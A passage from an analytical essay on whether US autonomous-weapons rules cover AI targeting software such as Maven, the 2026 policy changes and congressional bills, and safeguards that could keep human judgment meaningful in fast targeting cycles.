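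The case with the approving officer is harder to accept, because one click exempts the same combination of model, label and drone from the strictest review. If the truck is carrying irrigation pipes, the drone will still destroy it unless the officer notices. Yet the directive sets no minimum for how long the officer must look or what evidence they must see. It is also debatable whether someone working at a target board "operates" a weapon system at all.

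The rule also draws an odd distinction when an officer approves several targets at once. An officer who approves a list of 200 separately identified trucks with one click has presumably selected them, but one who approves "every launcher in the valley" has not selected the launchers, because a general class of targets doesn't count as a specific target group. This prevents software from adding trucks to the list after the officer approves it, but the officer may know no more about the 200 trucks than about the launchers.

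### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive's best-known requirement, a weapon's design must "allow" its commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Department of Defense doesn't define "appropriate". In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the right level depends on the circumstances, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts. This flexibility is sensible, since a crew defending a ship against 40 missiles can't study each one.

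The wording requires only that a system "allow" the approving officer to exercise judgment, and a screen that lets the officer open the video does this even if no officer ever opens it. The training rules go somewhat further by requiring that operators be able to judge, but they don't set a test of whether anyone does. An army could probably satisfy the wording even if its officers accepted one entry after another.

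The phrase also doesn't mean that a person must approve every attack. A defense official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's text doesn't support this, since it defines weapons that attack without further input from an operator and explains how to get them approved. The official may have been describing current practice. Just Security knows of no reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also of no direct denial from the department.

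The British phrase is "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. "Involvement" is arguably weaker than "judgment", since a person can be involved without judging anything. Like the American phrase, the British one covers weapons but not software that advises the people who fire them.

### Is the kill chain itself a weapon?

The department says decision-support systems don't need the rules for autonomous weapons because a person makes the decision. The official quoted by NOTUS put responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". There is also a practical argument, since weather forecasts and fuel tables influence strikes too, and few people would want two under secretaries to approve forecasts and tables. But the department's position holds only if the person really makes the decision, and people in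 the simulated drone strikes often deferred to the robot while remaining formally in charge.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, takes nearly the opposite view. They argue that the existing definition covers systems based on what they do, whatever they are made of. If software picks the targets and commands the drones that hit them, they argue, the lethal decision happens in the software, so it should count as a weapon system too. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

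This would settle the case of a drone that acts directly on a recommendation, since nobody could treat the drone and the software as separate products. But it wouldn't cover a recommendation that an officer has to approve, because a person still intervenes. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is a much broader test than the definition they propose. A model that draws a box around a truck would meet the broader test even if three people review the box, because the box can lead to a kill. The essay doesn't resolve which test should apply.

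In Bondar and Mande's view, a wider definition would bring this software under proper rules so that the military could use more of it. The proposal isn't mainly meant to slow the software down. CSIS wants the military to build a common program for coordinating drones, with AI at its core, and to start experimenting with autonomy now while evaluating it carefully. Bondar and Mande warn that Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons in combat.

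Just Security recommends smaller changes. One concerns the term "specific target group". Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones search the area and attack tanks one by one, software is deciding which tanks belonged to the original formation. The commander selected a group that no longer exists, and the directive doesn't make clear whether that selection still counts.

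The other change concerns AI agents that plan and carry out a series of steps. The defense contractor Scale AI calls their use "agentic warfare", and according to *Just Security*, it is unclear where they would fall under the current definitions. This matters more for Maven than the scattered tanks do, because an agent that searches for vehicles, ranks them and writes the strike request does most of the target selection, while the officer performs the step that counts under the directive. *Just Security* calls for the department to classify such systems but doesn't propose a category.

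Classification is difficult partly because a weapon may be capable of more autonomy than its operators allow. Anduril's Altius drones can apparently carry out an entire mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether to engage each target. A weapon designed to be autonomous could therefore count as semi-autonomous because of the policy on its use. Likewise, if a targeting platform had an option to skip approval, military staff could change its category by changing that setting, without altering the models.

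The CSIS and Just Security proposals are more similar than they appear, because an officer's approval would probably still keep Maven out of the autonomous category under both. Redefining "weapon" is useful for software that launches strikes, but for software that advises people, it makes more sense to ask which testing and training duties should apply to advice. The House Armed Services Committee did roughly this in 2026.

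### The presidential order and the missing update

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the department to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The memorandum doesn't specify which definitions should change. The update must fit a policy that calls for removing "unnecessary barriers" to rapid use of AI but also requires rigorous testing and holds commanders accountable at every level. The department could therefore cite the policy either to weaken the review or to extend testing to Maven. The memorandum also rescinded an earlier national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance, which immediately ended some older safeguards.

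A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He listed recommendations separately, which avoided the dispute over whether software is a weapon. He also asked which civilian-harm staff were responsible for the risks of all three, a pointed question because civilian-harm teams had been cut deeply before the war with Iran. He requested answers by June 26 but told NOTUS the following week that he had heard nothing.

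Gallego worried mainly that 90 days is too short to work out how changes might endanger troops and civilians. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon and has since studied automation bias, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that the department had designed the directive to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more good by putting the human role in decisions about force into law. His confidence is reasonable for a drone that might hit its own side, because the military has a strong reason to fix that, but it is less reassuring for a wrong name on a target list, which the military may never notice.

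The update doesn't seem to have been published. A Pentagon list from August still showed the 2023 version, and no newer one was public by early December, three months after the deadline. The department may have finished a revision without releasing it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. Outsiders can judge American policy only by the 2023 text.

The department has moved faster on the weapons themselves. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by January 7. Bondar and Mande had hoped that a command of this kind would build the software that coordinates drones. The command's approved mission, as quoted by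 Vincent, is mostly about producing and sustaining "cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The command may end up responsible for targeting software, but its mission description is about machines that move and fight.

### Two bills in Congress

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defense policy bill on June 5, the day Trump signed the memorandum. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the bill would require guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. It lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations, which together cover almost everything Maven contributes to a strike, including the ranking of weapons.

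Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, while it is almost impossible to follow how an AI system reaches a decision. His reaction is also some evidence that the current directive leaves such systems out, since Congress wouldn't need to add Maven if it were already covered.

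The words "materially influence" are broad, perhaps too broad. They would plausibly cover a language model's summary that omits who owns the truck, but also an AI-generated weather forecast that leads a staff to postpone a raid. Much would depend on the guidelines, whose content the committee left largely to the Pentagon. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told the magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He also said controls shouldn't constrain AI unnecessarily, and warned that they may be hard to loosen in time as the software improves.

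The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is more detailed. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a text that would put the existing senior review into law and require staff to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The change from "allow" to "exercise" is important because an officer who is allowed to judge may still approve without looking. People would have to be able to supervise and stop the covered systems, which would have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. According to NOTUS, the bill would also require the military to incorporate appropriate human judgment when it plans attacks with AI. The bill still doesn't define such judgment.

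Records of target selection would help investigators reconstruct how a label or ranking arose, but they might not show whether the officer opened the video unless the department chose to record that too. The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If staff reported every wrong detection that an analyst rejected, the repository could help show how often people catch the software's mistakes, which no public source reports. But according to Liang, the office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, even though the bill could give it much more work.

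Neither text is law. The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9 on June 10. House members voted down the rule that would have set the terms of debate, and on July 13 they closed off another vote on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In early December the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* still listed the bill under floor action and had no final text. Any compromise between the chambers could adopt the House's broad scope, the Senate's specific duties, both or neither.

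### When software starts the action

A change to the US doctrine on how American staff choose targets was reported in June. According to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language article from Russian state media, the revised doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control, but stresses that people initiate actions under the present rules. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) attributes the story to Bloomberg. These are poor sources for exact wording, and Sputnik has an interest in making American policy look reckless. But Sputnik quotes a Joint Staff spokesperson, who said the changes resulted from several years of study.

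Much depends on what "initiates" covers. Software might initiate a second look at the truck by a surveillance drone, which could save the driver's life. But if it initiates a strike that an officer can stop, the directive would treat the software and weapon together as a supervised autonomous weapon, which would normally require senior approval. A line in a doctrine manual wouldn't remove that requirement.

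The officer's task would also change. At present, the strike on the truck needs approval from the officer at the target board. The officer may approve it without judging the target, but if the officer is distracted, nothing happens. Under monitoring, the strike would go ahead unless the officer intervened in time, so overload or a broken screen would lead to an attack instead of a delay.

### Duties that apply either way

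The law of war, including the duty to take feasible precautions, applies to an attack whether or not the software used in it counts as a weapon, so investigators can ask whether the checks before the strike on the Minab school were adequate without first deciding how to classify Maven. But these duties fall on the people who plan and approve attacks. They don't require a developer to pass a test before a headquarters starts using a new ranking program.

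Separate department policies require lawyers to review a weapon before the military buys or modifies it. This covers a drone that receives Maven's recommendations, but whether it covers Maven itself depends on whether Maven counts as a weapon. Most NATO allies, unlike the United States, have a somewhat broader duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". An allied lawyer could argue that a platform that changes how an army selects targets is a new method of warfare, even though it doesn't fire weapons.

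The department's AI principles, adopted in 2020, apply to AI in general and require staff to use appropriate judgment and care, understand the technology, test it for its intended uses and be able to switch it off. One principle is that an AI capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses". A detector that looks for vehicles in desert terrain meets this fairly easily, but a language model that answers whatever an officer types doesn't, because nobody can list all its uses in advance or test them all. The June memorandum also requires rigorous testing, to the White House's standard, of all AI that national security agencies adopt, which would include Maven.

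These policies don't set up anything like the senior review, so their effect depends on the offices that enforce them. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an article from the small news site Bureaucracy Times about a Government Accountability Office audit, reports that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70 percent understaffed. Nearly half of the department's responsible AI plan was unfinished, and the main council for coordinating the work hadn't met for months.

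## Which safeguards could keep human judgment in a fast process?

Requiring a person to approve each strike doesn't ensure that the person judges it. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Whether an officer examines the evidence and can act on a doubt depends partly on what the screen shows and how many targets are waiting. There are hardly any public military tests of measures that might help, but hospitals and airports have tried similar ones for years.

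### Records that expire

An entry in a target database could have an expiry date, after which staff can't select it for a strike until someone has checked it again. This addresses the failure at Minab, where commanders could bypass the alerts about old intelligence. An expiry date would have removed the school from the list unless someone had renewed its entry.

The date should move forward only when someone examines new evidence about the place, such as a recent picture, and not when someone rereads the old file. Corrections also have to reach the original database. CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Besides rechecking old intelligence, the platform can now help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian, and staff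 must follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets. But Maven can't correct the military's main databases, so a mistake an analyst catches in Maven may come back in the next list.

Nobody seems to have tested expiry dates for targets, but the work they would require is easy to estimate. If a command kept 5,000 fixed targets and each check took 15 minutes, one round would take 1,250 hours. Four rounds a year would occupy about three full-time analysts, mostly before any war began. Military experts told Semafor that reviewers would normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike anyway. If something looked odd, they would ask for computer vision to compare satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab.

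Finding people to check targets is harder, because Hegseth cut the civilian-harm teams that used to help confirm that targets were military, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. Software could do a first check. The Decoder mentions automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. That might well have caught the school in Minab, but it would miss a school that isn't on those maps.

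Any expiry date can fail when analysts are rushed. Before the war with Iran, they updated missile launchers and aircraft first because these posed the most immediate threat, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. That priority is sensible as long as the buildings they had no time to check come off the list. If a commander can renew a thousand entries with one order, the expiry date serves only as another warning.

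### Alerts that need a reason

*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes two kinds of alert in hospital software. A soft stop usually requires only that the doctor acknowledge it. A hard stop blocks the order, or allows it only after a significant step such as a call to a pharmacist. The alerts at Minab seem to have worked like soft stops.

A middle course is to ask users to give a reason under their own name. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a pilot trial of this approach. When a doctor prescribed an antibiotic for certain respiratory infections, the software summarized the guidelines and asked for a written justification, which colleagues could read in the patient's record. Doctors could leave the box empty, but the record then stated that no justification was given. Doctors who canceled the order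 didn't have to explain why.

The pilot found no significant effect. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that in a larger trial with the same methods, inappropriate prescribing fell 7 percentage points more with the measure than without it. The gain is useful but modest, and the doctors had also received training in the guidelines.

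The design would suit a target board. An officer with no time could still proceed, investigators could later see who had done so without giving a reason, and removing a target would take less work than keeping it. Writing a one-sentence reason might take half a minute. Each reason has to concern a single target, because otherwise a commander could write "operational necessity" once for 400 entries without considering any of them.

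People start to ignore alerts when they get too many. Clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts, according to research cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss correct alerts.

Many overrides are nevertheless correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 warnings about drug interactions, of which clinicians accepted 40 percent. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68 percent of them appropriate. The rest put some patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. If hundreds of target files carried an alert that they were two years old, officers would probably override many of those alerts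 too. An alert that the latest picture shows a playground gives the officer a much better reason to stop.

Hard stops are stronger safeguards, but they can also cause harm. The review of computerized alerts describes one near hard stop that caused clinically important delays in treatment. Hard stops make more sense when the target is a building than when it is a vehicle about to leave.

### Showing doubt, source and age

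A target card could show the classifier's score, the source of the evidence and the date of the newest picture next to the button that approves the strike. A doubtful classification would then be harder to overlook than if the card showed only a label. Delta's records already keep the source and time of each sighting, but users have to open the record to see them. The card should show the date of the evidence rather than the last edit, because someone may have edited an old entry without looking at anything new.

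Under a proposal on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, the operator would state aloud the recommendation, confidence score, model and data source, and the commander would acknowledge each by name before authorizing the strike. This might take 15 seconds. In the proposal's imagined example, a commander has 90 seconds to decide on a target with a confidence score of 0.94, from a file built over 16 hours by allied staff the commander has never met. No test results support the procedure, but it would at least make the commander aware of how much of the judgment happened elsewhere.

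A confidence score of 0.94 can also be falsely reassuring if the model is overconfident, as the Air Force's experimental target-recognition program was. It would be more useful to show how often the model has been right in similar terrain and weather, or to state that nobody has tested it in such conditions.

Information that users can ignore may have little effect. The review of computerized alerts found that every study of passive alerts reported positive results, but none was a randomized trial, and it concluded that alerts that interrupt the user are likely to work better. A better display is easy enough to add that it is worth having, but relying on it alone would be unwise.

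### A reviewer who hasn't seen the answer

A second analyst could receive the picture without the software's box or label and write down what it shows. This keeps the analyst from deferring to the software, but only if the answer goes straight to the approving officer. In the simulated drone strikes, people often gave up their own first answers when the robot disagreed, and an analyst who can revise the answer after seeing the label may do the same.

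Evidence that a second person catches more is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people searching in pairs were less prone to miss rare targets and another in which they weren't. Where possible, the second person should also have evidence from another sensor, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

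If a second review takes five minutes, checking all of the roughly 340 targets a day in Iran would require 28 hours of work, or about four people on eight-hour shifts. The review could delay each strike by less than five minutes if it happens while others choose a weapon. The Cove suggests requiring a second reviewer only above a fixed threshold, such as a high estimate of civilian harm, and setting the maximum delay in advance.

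### Planted false targets

At many airports, software inserts pre-recorded images of guns and bombs into the X-rays of real bags. Many countries require this practice, called threat image projection, and use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). A screener who spots the false threat learns at once that it was a test.

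A targeting cell could plant wrong entries in the same way, such as a farm truck labeled "launcher", and count how many its analysts reject. Analysts may miss a larger share of wrong entries as the software improves. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when 2 percent of images contain a threat instead of half, people find a smaller share of the threats, look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. An analyst checking a list that is 98 percent right is in much the same position, because the wrong entries they have to find make up only 2 percent of it.

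Becker and colleagues tested planted targets with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10 percent of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 test displays, each followed by the right answer, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and hardly ever reported one that wasn't there. Searches of displays without a T took about 0.23 seconds longer, an increase of 8 percent. The test displays added more work than the slower searches did, because they made up a sixth of the total. In earlier research, forcing people to wait before answering had not solved the problem of missed targets.

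The planted targets helped mainly with real targets that resembled them, so a cell that plants images of cows labeled as tanks will probably not get better at noticing schools with old military labels. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that unrealistic images could make the airport system less effective. Searching for letters is very different from judging satellite pictures, but trained radiologists and airport screeners miss rare targets too. Planted targets would probably help in a targeting cell as well, though the size of the benefit is unknown.

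Planted entries would also show what share of mistakes people catch, a figure that is now missing. If analysts catch 200 of 400 planted entries, their true catch rate is probably between 45 and 55 percent. But a single analyst who catches 10 of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 72 percent, so a month of results would be a poor basis for punishing anyone.

A planted target could lead to a real strike, so the software would have to block every one before anyone assigns a weapon to it. Planted targets should also have invented locations in case the block fails.

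### Limits on approvals

Commanders could limit how many targets an officer may approve in an hour. A limit of 12 would allow an average of five minutes per target. One of Abraham's sources described spending 20 seconds on each, a pace that would allow 180 approvals an hour. If judgment is a limited resource that tiredness depletes, as Wood and Rebera argue, a limit should help, but nobody seems to have tested one on targeting staff.

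This safeguard would require few people. At the average pace in Iran, about 14 targets an hour, two approving officers on duty would be enough. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed four. If targets came in faster than the officers on duty could review them, some would have to wait, and staff would have to decide which ones to send to an officer first. Defenses against incoming missiles would need an exemption.

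An hourly limit on approvals gives officers time to review each target but doesn't ensure that they use it. An officer could approve 12 targets in four minutes and do other work for the rest of the hour. Planting test targets among the real ones would help reveal such rushed approvals.

### When a check costs lives

Soldiers rightly object that delay kills people too. Andreasen writes in his Modern War Institute article that a vehicle can reach cover or leave a weapon's range while a report is still traveling. A launcher can also fire in that time. Delays also add up, since five two-minute checks done in sequence would take ten minutes. This is a strong argument against applying every check to every target, but the danger of waiting varies enormously from one target to another.

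Suppose a two-minute check catches half of all wrong entries. The other numbers below are invented too.

| | Moving launcher | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the entry is wrong | 10% | 1% |
| Civilians killed if it is wrong | 2 | 100 |
| Lives that a timely strike saves if it is right | 5 | 50 |
| Chance of losing that benefit in two minutes | 10% | 0.0014% |
| Expected deaths that the check prevents | 0.10 | 0.50 |
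| Expected deaths that the delay causes | 0.45 | 0.0007 |

For the launcher, the delay causes more deaths than the check prevents unless the chance of a wrong entry is above one in three. For the building, the check prevents about 700 times as many deaths as the delay causes. The figure of 0.0014 percent assumes that the building has a 1 percent chance of losing its military importance in a day. Even a check that took a whole day and caught only as many mistakes would prevent about as many deaths as the delay caused.

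This arithmetic doesn't determine whether a strike is lawful, and nobody could do it during a fight. But a commander can set rules beforehand that require a recent picture and a second reviewer for every building, and shorter checks for vehicles. The Cove proposes a table of standards that vary with the stage of targeting, the tempo and the AI's role, but leaves the cells empty.

Some checks on moving targets can also happen without delaying the strike. If a drone needs ten minutes to reach the launcher, an analyst can spend two of those minutes checking the target again, as long as the crew gets the result while it can still turn the drone away. This doesn't work for a missile that nobody can redirect after launch.

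### Measuring correct decisions

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use targeting systems to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If commanders judge a cell by how quickly it strikes, hitting the wrong building counts as a success, deciding to leave a building alone doesn't count, and every safeguard above makes the cell look worse.

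According to *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria*, an American accreditation body used a similar measure for hospitals. It assessed them by whether pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arrival, and later extended this to six, although there was little evidence for any specific limit. A doctor who isn't sure of the diagnosis can meet such a standard by giving antibiotics before finding out whether the patient has pneumonia.

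A better measure is the time until a correct decision. *Impact of rapid pathogen detection in ICU patients with suspected pneumonia*, a trial with 20 patients in each group, measured the time until patients received an appropriate antibiotic. The median was 7 hours with a rapid test and 72 hours under standard care. Within a week, 95 percent of patients in the rapid-test group had received appropriate treatment, compared with 80 percent under standard care. Treatment was both faster and more often appropriate because the test gave doctors better evidence sooner.

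In his Modern War Institute article, Andreasen proposes that exercises measure the time from detection to a correct engagement decision. He would also measure the quality of each target's history. Suppose two teams receive 100 entries, ten of them wrong. One team spends two minutes on each entry and approves them all. The other spends four minutes on each and rejects eight of the wrong entries without rejecting any real targets. Measured by time to strike, the first team does twice as well, but it makes 90 correct decisions while the second makes 98.

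The average time to a correct decision would still favor the first team, because it would leave out that team's ten mistakes. The measure therefore has to include the share of entries each team gets right, as the pneumonia trial did. Correct rejections have to count as much as correct strikes, or officers will still gain nothing by rejecting an entry.

The organizers of an exercise know which targets are real, but in a war someone has to find out afterwards, and a report on physical damage isn't enough. Commanders could have people outside the targeting cell fully review a random sample of strikes and rejected targets. Until they do, time to strike will remain easier to measure than how often targets are identified correctly.
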